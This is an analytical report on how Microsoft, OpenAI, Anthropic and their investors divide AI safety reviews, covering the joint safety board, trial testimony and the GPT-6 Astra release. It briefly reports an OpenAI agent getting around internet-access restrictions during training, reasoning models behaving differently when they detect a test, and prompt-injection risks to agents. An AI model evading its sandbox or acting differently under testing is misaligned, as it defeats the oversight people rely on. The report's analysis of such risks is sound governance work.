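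Murati's evidence is strong on the point it covers, because she spoke with Altman herself, checked his claim with Kwon, whom he had relied on, and testified under oath. But she had briefly been OpenAI's interim chief executive after the directors fired Altman, and she led a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab, by the time she testified, so she was not a neutral observer. Kwon could best say what legal advice he gave. If he said, for example, that a review was probably unnecessary, Altman may have passed that on as a firm answer without meaning to deceive anybody.

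Murati's testimony does not establish that GPT-4 Turbo was released without review. OpenAI's lawyers had raised this point in October 2025, when they deposed Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and former chief scientist. In autumn 2023 Sutskever had written a memo to some of the directors with a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". He testified that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. He also said he had once thought he knew whether Altman wanted it to, but had since realised he did not. All the screenshots in that section of the memo had come from Murati, and he had never spoken to Kwon about the matter.

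The case against Altman rests almost entirely on Murati's account. Sutskever's memo repeats what she told him, so he is not a second witness. But the memo shows that she made the complaint in 2023, well before Musk sued, which makes it much less likely that she shaped her story to suit the lawsuit.

Altman testified on 12 May 2026. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes a fight over whether either man could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control. Musk's side used evidence from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to cross-examine Altman. Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026) also presents his honesty as a main theme of the day. Altman denied that OpenAI and Microsoft had tried to "steal a charity" and argued that OpenAI could raise the money it needed only with a for-profit structure. This answered Musk's lawsuit, but it does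 not explain what he told Murati about the lawyers.

OpenAI responded mostly by pointing to its general safety record. Questioned by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell agreed that in her "speculative opinion" the company's approach to safety was better than xAI's. TechCrunch also notes that OpenAI publishes evaluations of its models and shares its safety framework. These are fair points in a lawsuit brought by xAI's founder, but they have little to do with whether OpenAI followed its own review process in 2023.

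Musk wanted the court to turn OpenAI back into a nonprofit. By September 2026 that had not happened, Altman was still chief executive, and Microsoft was still a shareholder. Even a clear ruling on OpenAI's charitable promises would not have settled whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review or received one.

### Who failed to do what

| | India test | Bing launch | GPT-4 enhancements | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
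| Date | Late 2022 | February 2023 | Probably December 2022 | Autumn 2023 |
| Who acted | Microsoft | Microsoft | Altman, reporting to directors | Altman, speaking to Murati |
| Alleged failure | Tested the model on the public before the board's review | Ignored OpenAI's advice to wait | Claimed three approvals when there was one | Misreported legal advice on whether a review was necessary |
| Did anything reach users unreviewed? | Yes, by several accounts | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
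| Sworn evidence | Campbell | None known | Toner, on how little directors knew in general | Murati, with Sutskever repeating her account |

Microsoft acted alone in India. OpenAI had little practical way to stop it, because Microsoft could run GPT-4 on its own servers. OpenAI could have protested, or withheld its next model until Microsoft promised to follow the rules, but either would have meant a quarrel with the company that supplied nearly all of OpenAI's computing power. The joint board was supposed to give OpenAI a say over what Microsoft did with its models, and the India test suggests that this worked only as long as Microsoft cooperated.

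With GPT-4 Turbo, the danger was that OpenAI would exempt itself from review. Its chief executive wanted to launch the model, and the company's own lawyers handled the question of whether it needed a review. Microsoft could have objected as a partner in the board, but it also planned to sell the model, so neither company had much commercial reason to complain if the model skipped the review. It would have been harder for OpenAI to exempt itself if the rules had let someone outside both product teams decide which models needed a review, or if there had been a written legal opinion that Murati could read herself.

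OpenAI's directors had a different complaint. They had no seat on the joint board, as far as is known, and did not approve each launch, but their job was to supervise Altman. To do that, they needed to know what the joint board had approved and whether anyone had bypassed it. They could not have done this job with false or missing information, even if every model had been safe.

Toner testified that she learned about the November 2022 launch of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, according to Lopatto's (2026) live coverage of her deposition. She said that she was not surprised, because she was used to the directors "not being very informed about things", and that this led her to believe Altman did not want to help them oversee the company. Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, reports that she presented the launch as an example of a wider pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight.

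Unlike the India test, the ChatGPT launch involved no known breach of the joint board's rules. OpenAI may have reviewed ChatGPT thoroughly without telling its directors. Microsoft would have bypassed the joint board in the India test even if Altman had told the directors everything about it.

If the joint board had reported to executives and directors at the same time, as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group later had to, the directors would not have had to ask Altman which of the three enhancements had approval. Such reporting would not have helped them with the India test, because there was no review to report.

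### The episodes and Altman's dismissal

On 17 November 2023 the directors fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They did not mention the joint board, but their complaint closely fits the three enhancements and the silence about India. TechCrunch counts the India test among the red flags that came before the firing.

The directors had other grievances too. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* says they were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which had $175 million to invest in young companies. Toner said in her deposition that one starting point for the decision was Sutskever confiding some of his own concerns. Fortune (2026) reports that the directors talked among themselves about "a pattern of behavior". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that several witnesses, including Toner and McCauley, had concerns about Altman's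 truthfulness.

Sutskever's evidence shows that the GPT-4 Turbo story reached the directors through a 52-page memo. He wrote it after the independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, asked him to collect material. The memo began by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and setting his executives against each other, and one section covered the joint board. Sutskever did not send it to Altman because he feared that Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear, so Altman had no chance to give his side of the GPT-4 Turbo story before the directors acted on the memo.

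In his deposition, Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. He also said that secondhand knowledge should be "an invitation for further investigation". Calling Kwon or checking the joint board's records might have settled within a day whether GPT-4 Turbo had needed a review and whether it had received one. Toner had checked the three enhancements this way, so the earlier story is better founded, even though it comes from a book and Murati's comes from sworn testimony.

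The India test was probably the weakest ground for dismissing Altman, although it was the clearest breach. Microsoft ran the test, and OpenAI's directors had no authority over its staff. They could blame Altman only for not telling them, and that depended on what he knew and when. The three enhancements gave them a better case, because he had told the board something specific that the documents contradicted.

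Within days, pressure from staff and executives brought Altman back. Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Toner gave her own account in May 2024. Fortune (2024) acknowledged that it could look like resentment over the failed attempt to remove Altman, but also cited criticism from Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher who had just left OpenAI. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint was about OpenAI's general priorities, so it gives some support to Toner's description of the company but does not confirm what she said about the joint board.

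### How much the missed review mattered

Campbell told the jury that the model used in the India test presented no great risk, but that OpenAI needed to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". She argued that people should be able to rely on a safety process being followed by the time a model comes along for which it really matters.

Her judgement of the risk looks right. GPT-4 could produce false, offensive or manipulative text, as the early Bing chatbot memorably did, but there is no sign that the India test caused grave harm. Skipping the review may have mattered even less because the review was not very rigorous at the time. Toner compared building AI models to alchemy and said there was no clear-cut way to test their safety. Lopatto reports that Toner described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. A review in late 2022 might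 well have let the test go ahead with few changes.

However, GPT-4 is much easier to call low-risk now than it was at the time. The review was partly meant to discover what the model could do. If the product team can skip it whenever they expect no harm, it will catch only the dangers they already suspect. Microsoft's staff may have guessed correctly about GPT-4, but with the same confidence they could have skipped the review of a more dangerous model.

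A company could reasonably object that search engines run too many small trials to give each one a full review. If every trial had to wait for a joint committee, the committee would soon approve most of them without reading the documents. The joint board could have exempted tests below a certain size, or let one person from each company clear them quickly. Microsoft could then legitimately have run a small test in India, and OpenAI would have known about it beforehand. Nothing known about the India test suggests that it used such an exemption.

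Campbell's argument about precedent also depends on what people inside the two companies learned from the episode. If Microsoft's managers had faced a serious inquiry afterwards, the missed review might have strengthened the board by showing that breaking the rules had consequences. Hilton's recollection suggests otherwise. About a year later, Altman and Murati disagreed about whether OpenAI's own model had to go to the board. There is no evidence that Altman had the India test in mind, but by then OpenAI's leaders had seen Microsoft bypass the joint board without any known penalty.

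## What Microsoft checks itself and what it takes from OpenAI

Microsoft's licence lets it run OpenAI's models on its own servers and build products on them. According to OpenAI's summary of the terms renegotiated in October 2025, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including the weights, the architecture (the network's design) and the code for running and fine-tuning the models. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples.

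Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's research for a shorter period, through 2030 or until an independent panel confirms that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first. These rights cover OpenAI's confidential methods for developing models, as well as models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use.

This agreement extended Microsoft's licence to models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI does not define that phrase or name anyone to decide what is appropriate, and the independent panel's only stated job is to confirm AGI. The condition might require strict filters, better security for the weights or limits on who may buy access, or it might require nothing beyond Microsoft's usual practice. It applies only to models developed after AGI, so it has no known effect on those Microsoft sells today. The companies amended their agreement again in April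 2026, making the licence non-exclusive, and they may have changed other terms too.

### Using a model and seeing its test results

Microsoft has the weights on its servers, so it can test a model in ways that ordinary customers cannot. Its staff could switch off the filters, fine-tune the model to remove its refusals and measure what it can do. But the weights contain no record of what OpenAI's testers tried, which attacks worked or how earlier versions scored. Microsoft's research rights might extend to OpenAI's testing methods, which are arguably part of developing a model, but Microsoft still wouldn't know the results. OpenAI's summary of the licence does not mention access to safety evidence. If the joint board no longer meets, Microsoft has to rely on what OpenAI publishes or agrees to share, or test the model itself.

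The licence may also entitle Microsoft to a copy of a model that OpenAI holds back as unready for customers, such as GPT-6.1 Astra. Neither company has said publicly whether OpenAI's decision would stop Microsoft from using the model. Microsoft's India test of GPT-4 shows why it would help to have this in writing.

### The checks Microsoft runs

Microsoft's main internal rulebook for AI is its Responsible AI Standard, which it recently rewrote. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the new version has a Developer Chapter for the models, cloud services and applications that Microsoft builds, and a Deployer Chapter for finished applications that it takes from other companies. An OpenAI model on Azure fits neither description well, since Microsoft didn't build it and it isn't a finished application. It most likely comes under the Standard as a component of something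 Microsoft built, such as the cloud service that offers it or a Copilot assistant that uses it. In that case, Microsoft's teams have to show that the service or assistant is safe enough, and they may largely take the model inside it as given.

Microsoft's checks begin with an impact assessment, in which product teams must consider uses they did not design or test the system for, according to its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a submission to a voluntary OECD reporting scheme. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI then looks more closely at "sensitive uses", which could affect a person's legal status or opportunities in life, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The office received more than 450 such cases between July 2025 and June 2026, and nearly 30% of them were systems Microsoft was building for particular customers. OpenAI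 could not do these checks because it doesn't know which hospital or bank will use its model, or for what.

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018 and keeps it independent of the product teams. In its OECD submission, Microsoft says that this central team tests the models and products the company classes as high-risk, while "the teams developing them" generally test the rest. That rule works for Microsoft's own models, but the team that developed an OpenAI model works at OpenAI.

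The central team ran more than 100 operations in 2025. Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. The periods differ, and one operation may cover several products, but most launches must have relied on product teams to red-team their own work. Microsoft's testers worked on the bare GPT-4 model alongside OpenAI's testers. Microsoft gives no comparable account of testing a newer OpenAI model in its 2026 description of how it develops and releases AI.

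Microsoft measures how common such problems are with an expanded version of the automated method it applied to Bing. In 2024 it extended the method to election information and copyrighted material, and began testing spoken conversations by transcribing them first. It has since put more effort into measuring offensive cyber abilities and psychological harm, and added benchmarks for biology research.

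Microsoft has reason to be cautious about these results. Its researchers found "significant validity gaps" in the common practice of having one AI system grade another, and warned that it can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. Tests that Microsoft runs can also still depend on OpenAI. In the Bing tests, the grader was OpenAI's GPT-4, which also powered the product.

Microsoft adds its own filters on Azure. It made them part of its OpenAI service and says that in 2023 it also turned them on by default for Meta's Llama 2. One of the newer defences against prompt injection, called spotlighting, marks text from outside sources so the model can tell it apart from trusted instructions. Filters like these can work with models from several developers, so it makes sense for a cloud company to provide them.

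Microsoft then decides for itself whether to release the product. Employees answer a short set of factual questions, and a tool uses the answers to assign the requirements the product must meet. Reviewers check the results before launch. This process saves time, but if an employee misunderstands a question, a risky product could face less demanding requirements than it should. Microsoft says it has added quality checks to catch such mistakes.

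Microsoft's account of Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that can send emails and arrange meetings in a company's Microsoft 365 software, illustrates what a review covers. Cowork needed a sensitive-use review because it can act by itself. The reviewers and the AI Red Team identified prompt injection, harmful content and inaccurate work as the main risks. The product team ran its own tests and required users to approve certain actions. Microsoft released Cowork to a limited group in March 2026 and generally in June. It reports that the tests showed more resistance to these problems but gives no scores. The review dealt with what an agent might do in an office, where Microsoft knows most, and is much less informative about whether the underlying model could help somebody build a weapon.

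| Task | For an OpenAI model | How to class it |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyberattack and autonomy tests | OpenAI runs them, and Microsoft has published no general duty to repeat them | Accepted from OpenAI |
| Training the model to refuse | OpenAI does it | Accepted from OpenAI |
| Red teaming the bare model | The companies did it together for GPT-4, but practice for newer models is unclear | Shared in 2022, now unclear |
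| Impact assessment | Microsoft assesses its own product or service | Added by Microsoft |
| Red teaming and measuring the product | Microsoft does both, sometimes with outside experts | Added by Microsoft, with some overlap |
| Filters on Azure | Microsoft supplies them | Added by Microsoft |
| Release approval | OpenAI approves the model, and Microsoft approves its own service or product | Repeated independently |

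The fifth row shows an overlap because both companies may test whether a model produces, for example, instructions for self-harm. Microsoft's test is still useful because its filters and standing instructions can change the model's answer.

### Two documents to be read together

In its October 2023 submission to the UK government, Microsoft said that its answers and OpenAI's "should be read together" for a full account of the safety practices behind OpenAI's models in Microsoft's products. Microsoft described the arrangement fairly, and in doing so admitted that it could not alone give a complete account of the safety of products it was selling.

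For the other half of the account, Microsoft referred readers to OpenAI's policy on risky capabilities, which was still "in-progress." By then, Bing had been running on GPT-4 for eight months.

In its document, each company describes its own work but doesn't list the tasks it expects the other to do. If both leave out a task, a reader cannot tell whether someone does it and they forgot to mention it, or nobody does it. A single table showing which company does each task would have been more useful to the government than two long essays.

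Microsoft's 2026 account of how it develops and releases AI is easier to follow but less explicit about OpenAI. Microsoft says its platforms and applications may use other companies' models, but its examples at the model stage are all models it built or modified. As a result, it describes in detail how it tests one of its own image generators but gives very little information about how it decides to accept a model from OpenAI.

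### Tests for the most dangerous capabilities

Microsoft's rules for the most serious risks are in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, first published in February 2025 and revised a year later. In the revised version, Microsoft says the framework "governs first party frontier model development at Microsoft", meaning the development of Microsoft's own models.

The detailed rules on scope are slightly wider, but they probably do not require Microsoft to test an OpenAI model just because it offers that model on Azure. Microsoft screens any model that comes under the frontier-model requirements of laws such as the EU AI Act. Read alone, this rule could include OpenAI's models. But under a separate rule, Microsoft screens a model, including another company's, if it fine-tunes that model with more than a third of the computing used to make the original. Microsoft would hardly need this second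 rule if it already screened every OpenAI model it sold.

Microsoft's fine-tuning threshold is very high. If Microsoft does not know how much computing went into another company's model, it assumes 10²⁵ calculations, so screening starts when fine-tuning uses about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Teaching a model an insurance company's vocabulary would take a tiny fraction of that. Yet for models already inside the framework, Microsoft treats even the ability to fine-tune them as a change that could require a new assessment, so it evidently recognises that fine-tuning can matter for safety well below its threshold for bringing in an outside model.

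Microsoft tests models covered by the framework at two levels. It first screens them with benchmarks for general abilities such as scientific reasoning, software engineering and tool use. It does this during the first and longest phase of training, at the end of that phase, after later training, before deployment, and at least every six months afterward. If a model shows frontier-level abilities, testers assess it more deeply, trying to bring out the most it can do, for example by fine-tuning it or giving it tools. They then rate each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical.

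The thresholds for "high" give a sense of what the testers are looking for:

- For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the model gives meaningful help to someone with a general science education in developing and delivering a known threat, or to an expert in creating a new one.
- In cyberattacks, it gives meaningful help to a low-to-medium-skilled attacker in carrying out highly disruptive or destructive attacks.
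- On autonomy, it completes a range of tasks that would take a person several days and recovers from complicated errors, or does the vast majority of coding work at an expert's level.

Microsoft must reduce a high or critical rating to medium or low before it deploys the model. It then tests the model again with the safeguards in place. Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. If Microsoft cannot reduce the risk enough, it promises to pause development and deployment.

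Microsoft is responsible for the weapons, cyber and autonomy tests on its own models, and it brings in outsiders where it thinks they are needed. Over the past year it worked with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In 2026 it signed testing agreements with government institutes in the United States and Britain. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* says the British agreement includes research on how to evaluate high-risk capabilities and the safeguards against them.

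For OpenAI's models, OpenAI is responsible for these tests under its Preparedness Framework. This division already existed in 2023, when Microsoft promised outside testing for dangers such as biological and cyber risks, but only for powerful new models that it might train itself. Microsoft's OECD submission does not clarify the division either, because Microsoft refers to "AI models and products" in general in its answers on testing and ties its promises about the most serious risks to models under the Frontier Governance Framework.

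Microsoft's experts might well run weapons or cyber tests on a powerful new OpenAI model, since its wider governance programme applies to models it deploys as well as those it develops. But Microsoft has not published a rule that requires these tests or a threshold at which it would refuse to sell the model.

### GPT-6 Astra in Microsoft Foundry

OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026 with a critical rating for cybersecurity, the highest in OpenAI's framework. It was the first OpenAI model to reach that level, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). On 3 September Microsoft began offering it to customers in a limited-access programme through Foundry, the Azure service where customers choose AI models and build applications on them. By 14 September it was open to every Foundry customer, according to Microsoft's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026),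 which had by then replaced the original announcement.

OpenAI had also released Astra to selected customers before making it widely available. Microsoft may have judged for itself that a gradual launch was wise, or it may have followed OpenAI's schedule.

The safety claims about the model itself came from OpenAI. Microsoft reported that OpenAI "describes Astra as its most aligned model to date", meaning roughly that it does what developers and users intend more reliably than earlier models. As evidence, Microsoft cited evaluations that OpenAI planned to publish. It kept that wording when it opened Astra to everyone. Microsoft may have seen the results privately, but it reported no tests of its own on Astra and did not mention the critical rating.

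Microsoft contributed controls around the model, including identity checks, encryption, private networks, content filters, monitoring and tools that let customers run safety evaluations. Most of these protect a customer's data or limit what the customer's staff and AI agents can access. Content filters and monitoring are aimed more at deliberate misuse by a customer.

Astra can also operate software on a person's behalf by reading the screen and using the controls. Microsoft warned that content on the screen might be "designed to influence an agent's behavior", which is another example of prompt injection. It advised customers to restrict the agent's credentials and have a person approve important actions. Foundry provides tools for this, but Microsoft stated that customers are still responsible for choosing and configuring them.

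The refusals that OpenAI trained into Astra come with the weights, but any separate filters that OpenAI runs on its own service would protect Foundry customers only if Microsoft ran them too or built something equivalent. Such filters could matter a great deal for a model with a critical cyber rating. In the announcement, Microsoft listed content filtering in general terms and did not explain whether it had added anything specifically against cyberattacks.

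If Microsoft had trained Astra and given it the same rating, its framework would have required it to reduce the risk to medium and test the model again. Microsoft has published no such rule for a model that OpenAI rates critical. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books*, points out that Microsoft was selling a model with this rating. Selling it isn't reckless in itself if OpenAI's safeguards work, but almost all the public evidence that they do has to come from OpenAI.

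Microsoft could have delayed Astra while it ran more tests, but a long delay would have had limited effect. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced on 8 September that Amazon's cloud customers could use the model too. After that, a delay at Microsoft would have protected only its own customers, and some of them would have gone to Amazon.

### Whether OpenAI's pause reached Azure

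In late September OpenAI announced a pause after one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access during training. According to the Press Trust of India, the pause covered "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for OpenAI's most capable models. Inference means running a trained model, so this wording could include customers' use of Astra as an agent. Press reports mostly treated the announcement as a pause in training.

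There is no good evidence that the pause reached Foundry. Microsoft's announcement came before the pause, so it cannot show whether Foundry was affected. Halting tool use there would have disabled much of what Microsoft was advertising, including Astra's ability to operate other software, and customers would have noticed quickly. It is more likely that OpenAI paused work on its own systems.

OpenAI might need Microsoft's help to stop customers' agents on Azure. Microsoft runs its own copy of the model, and OpenAI's October 2025 summary of the licence does not mention a right to recall a model or switch off one of its features, though the full contract may include such a right. Without it, OpenAI could warn Microsoft of a danger and ask it to act, but Microsoft would decide whether to do so.

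### Microsoft as a developer of advanced models

In June 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced seven new models that his division had developed in-house (Suleyman, 2026, *Building a hill-climbing machine*). He said the division was also building a "superintelligence lab". Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people.

When Microsoft trains a model itself, it can do safety work at the model stage. For its image generator MAI-Image-1, it removed violent material and images of child sexual abuse from the training data. It tested the model without filters, then added filters and tested those with its own attacks and an outside benchmark. Finally, it made the filters stricter for pictures of children, accepting that they would block some harmless requests. With an OpenAI model, Microsoft can do most of the testing and filtering, but OpenAI has already chosen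 the training data.

MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose reasoning model, is closer to OpenAI's models. Microsoft gave it to selected customers first and opened a public preview in August 2026. Microsoft says its main concerns during development were harmful content, the risks of AI agents and cyber misuse, but it does not give the test results in its transparency report.

Microsoft AI followed this in September with a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which it intends to use to guide model development from 2027. The 37-page draft is meant to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. The idea goes back to Suleyman's earlier plan for AI that is "subordinate, controllable, and designed to serve human interests" (Digital Watch, *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence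 at Microsoft*).

The code is a draft for future models, so it did not affect the release of Astra. Even a final version would not let Microsoft decide how OpenAI trains its models. Microsoft could also use the code as a purchasing standard by refusing to sell models that don't meet it, but it has shown no sign so far of planning to.

Training its own models could still change how Microsoft deals with OpenAI. Microsoft needs people who can test for weapons and cyber risks, and they could test OpenAI's models too. It will also have its own results for comparison, which should make it easier to notice if OpenAI's tests are weak. But the two companies now compete more directly, so OpenAI has more reason to withhold detailed test results, which can reveal how it trains its models and where they fail. Microsoft's best testers may also spend most of their time on Microsoft's models.

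### Specialisation or missing capacity

There is a good case for letting OpenAI do most of the model testing. It can test Astra during training and retrain it if something goes wrong, while Microsoft usually has to work with a finished model. Tests for biological weapons need rare experts and produce dangerous information, which are reasons not to have every cloud company repeat them. Microsoft also knows far more than OpenAI about how people will use its office software. An hour of its red team's time may do more good if spent on a new agent with access to a company's email than on a question OpenAI has already studied for months.

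The case against relying on OpenAI's tests is that OpenAI has a strong interest in the results. It wants to sell the product it is testing, and any mistake at the model stage reaches every cloud that offers the model. Microsoft also profits from the sale, but its testers would be a second group of people with different methods. Microsoft's researchers have found that reasoning models may behave differently when they detect a test, so a particular set-up can mislead even competent testers. A second team that tests the model in another way has a better chance of noticing the problem.

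Microsoft appears to have the means to check OpenAI's models itself. It has rights to the weights, a red team independent of its product teams, and working relationships with outside specialists. Microsoft would therefore find it hard to argue that it has no choice but to trust the developer, though a smaller company that resells a model through an API could reasonably say so.

The value of a second round of testing depends on how often it would change a decision. If Microsoft ran the same benchmarks as OpenAI, it would mostly confirm OpenAI's scores at considerable expense. It could learn more by running a few of the most serious tests with different methods on the exact version and filters that Azure customers will use. A high or critical rating from OpenAI would be a sensible trigger for these tests. Microsoft could then leave the testing of routine updates to OpenAI and still have its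 own evidence on models like Astra.

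## What Amazon and Google do about the safety of Anthropic's models

Anthropic decides for itself when a Claude model is safe enough to release. Its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets the rules for that decision and gives neither Amazon nor Google a role. The policy also doesn't mention a joint board like the one Microsoft and OpenAI have, although a private contract could still give an investor some part in the work.

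The clearest evidence of what an investor does in practice comes from June 2026, when Amazon's researchers found a way around the safeguards of a new Claude model, Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive told the US government. Three days after the model's launch, a government order led Anthropic to withdraw it.

### Who approves a Claude model

Anthropic's policy is voluntary, and the company revises it often. The first version dates from September 2023. A complete rewrite, version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026, and version 3.4 followed on 8 July.

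Before the rewrite, Anthropic had promised to reduce the risks of its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. That may be true, but the change leaves outsiders with fewer firm promises to hold the company to. Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the company says missing these goals would "reflect poorly" on it.

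The policy has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for new types. The third is for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out serious sabotage, and the fourth is for systems that can automate research, especially AI research. The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although Microsoft and OpenAI both have one. Anthropic says the policy is only one part of its safety work, so it may handle cyber risks under other rules. But the trouble over Fable 5 was about cyberattacks, which the company's main safety framework covered least.

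Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all the models it has released and some it uses only internally. Its own experts assess the risks and write the draft. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, make the final decision on whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for releasing or developing models. They tell the board only after they have approved the report.

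Anthropic can release a new model before the next Risk Report. If the model is significantly more capable than every model whose main risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis with the release. The Responsible Scaling Officer also has to approve "relevant" release decisions, so in an ordinary case the chief executive and this officer, a member of his staff, make the decision.

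The chief executive and the officer cannot approve the Risk Report alone in one situation. The board must also give its explicit approval if Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, and a major part of its reason for going ahead is that one more release would add little risk because competitors already sell something similar. The extra check is sensible, since almost any developer could use that argument to justify almost any release.

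The Responsible Scaling Officer also reviews major contracts, such as "deployment partnerships", to make sure they fit the policy. Anthropic's agreements to sell Claude through Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, the two companies' cloud services for AI models, seem to qualify. The policy doesn't give the two investors a right to check Anthropic's models in return.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft cannot serve as outside reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports because they are investors. Under Anthropic's rules, neither a reviewing organisation nor the people who do the work or their superiors may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The three investors could still comment on a draft as trusted outsiders, because Anthropic does not apply this restriction at that stage.

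Even a reviewer with no stake in Anthropic might publish comments only after a model is on sale. Anthropic must commission a full external review only when a report covers models that have crossed its threshold for automating AI research and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. It sends the report to the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

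### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. Anthropic told British competition officials in 2024 that the trust would elect more of the directors in future. Anthropic says the trust's purpose is to keep management in line with the company's mission of developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

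The trust gained more say over safety in April 2026. Anthropic's (2026) policy page lists three changes: the trust can now request an external review of a Risk Report, it approves the choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. The trust and the board must also both approve a report when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to existing risks.

The trustees cannot veto an ordinary release. If they thought a launch was reckless, they could replace some of the directors, and the new board might then replace the chief executive, but this would take much longer than the launch. Their power is better suited to dealing with repeated bad decisions than to stopping a single one. They also learn about Risk Reports from the people whose judgement they are supposed to oversee. Anthropic lowers the risk of a misleading briefing by giving the full reports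 to at least 200 employees and letting staff report breaches anonymously.

Unlike the members of the joint board, the trustees do not work for companies that profit from a launch. But they have to get their technical evidence from Anthropic or from reviewers whom Anthropic selects with the trustees' approval, whereas Microsoft brought its own engineers and red team to the joint review of GPT-4.

### What the investors' contracts allow

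In 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated whether Amazon's and Google's investments had given either company "material influence" over Anthropic. Material influence is the lowest level of control that can make a deal count as a merger under British law. The CMA was interested in commercial strategy rather than safety, but its decisions are among the best public sources on the investors' formal rights.

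Amazon's investment at the time consisted of loan notes that could convert into non-voting shares, according to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). Amazon could consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues and raise concerns about them. Anthropic also had to tell Amazon first about any possible change of control, so that Amazon could make a counteroffer. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* discloses this right, which is redacted in the full text.

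Google held non-voting shares and convertible notes in Anthropic but had no right to a board seat. According to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), it also had a side letter, a private agreement that gave it similar consultation rights. Google and Anthropic signed the first version in October 2022, but the CMA learned about it only in April 2024, while investigating Amazon. Anthropic told the CMA that, as far as it knew, none of the trustees worked or had worked at Google.

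The CMA concluded that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Other investors had the same or similar consultation rights, and their interests might differ from Google's. The CMA read many internal documents and found no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google on commercial policy. The two companies often communicated, but mostly about technical matters such as setting up computing and sales. None of the computing, sales or funding agreements required Google's consent for a particular course of action.

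The CMA did not decide whether Amazon has material influence over Anthropic, so it did not find Anthropic independent of both Amazon and Google. It had no jurisdiction either way, because Anthropic's annual turnover in Britain was below £70 million and Amazon and Anthropic together did not have a large enough share of any British market. It said that consultation rights and heavy dependence on a cloud supplier could, in principle, add up to material influence. Amazon has always denied having any.

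Amazon and Google can only advise Anthropic on significant business issues, and the list of those issues is blacked out in the published decisions. A model that might help criminals attack hospitals is surely a significant business issue in the ordinary sense, but the contracts may define the term more narrowly.

The FTC staff report of January 2025 covers the same subject less precisely, because FTC staff withheld which terms belonged to which partnership. At least one of the three cloud companies could consult with or advise its partner lab, and at least one received advance notice of important decisions. Some agreements may also let the companies place engineers in each other's offices. If Amazon or Google has these rights, its staff could learn a lot about a Claude model before release. The report also mentions that Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024, which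 made that partnership more like Anthropic's.

President Trump took office three days after the FTC issued the report, and the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke said in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) that the report's significance under the new administration was uncertain.

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Voting shares or board seat | Neither | Neither |
| Right to advise management | Yes | Yes |
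| Right to approve a release | None known | None known |
| CMA's view of its influence in 2024 | Left open | Not material |
| Competing models | Nova | Gemini |
| Part in the Fable 5 case | Its researchers reported a jailbreak | Unclear |

Since the two regulators collected their evidence, Amazon and Google have invested far more money in Anthropic, though their shares still carry no votes. In 2024 the CMA was reassured that Anthropic had arranged its supplies to avoid depending on a single company. Anthropic still has several suppliers, but it has promised to spend more than $100 billion with each of the two investors. Its turnover has also grown enough that the CMA would be more likely to have jurisdiction over a new deal.

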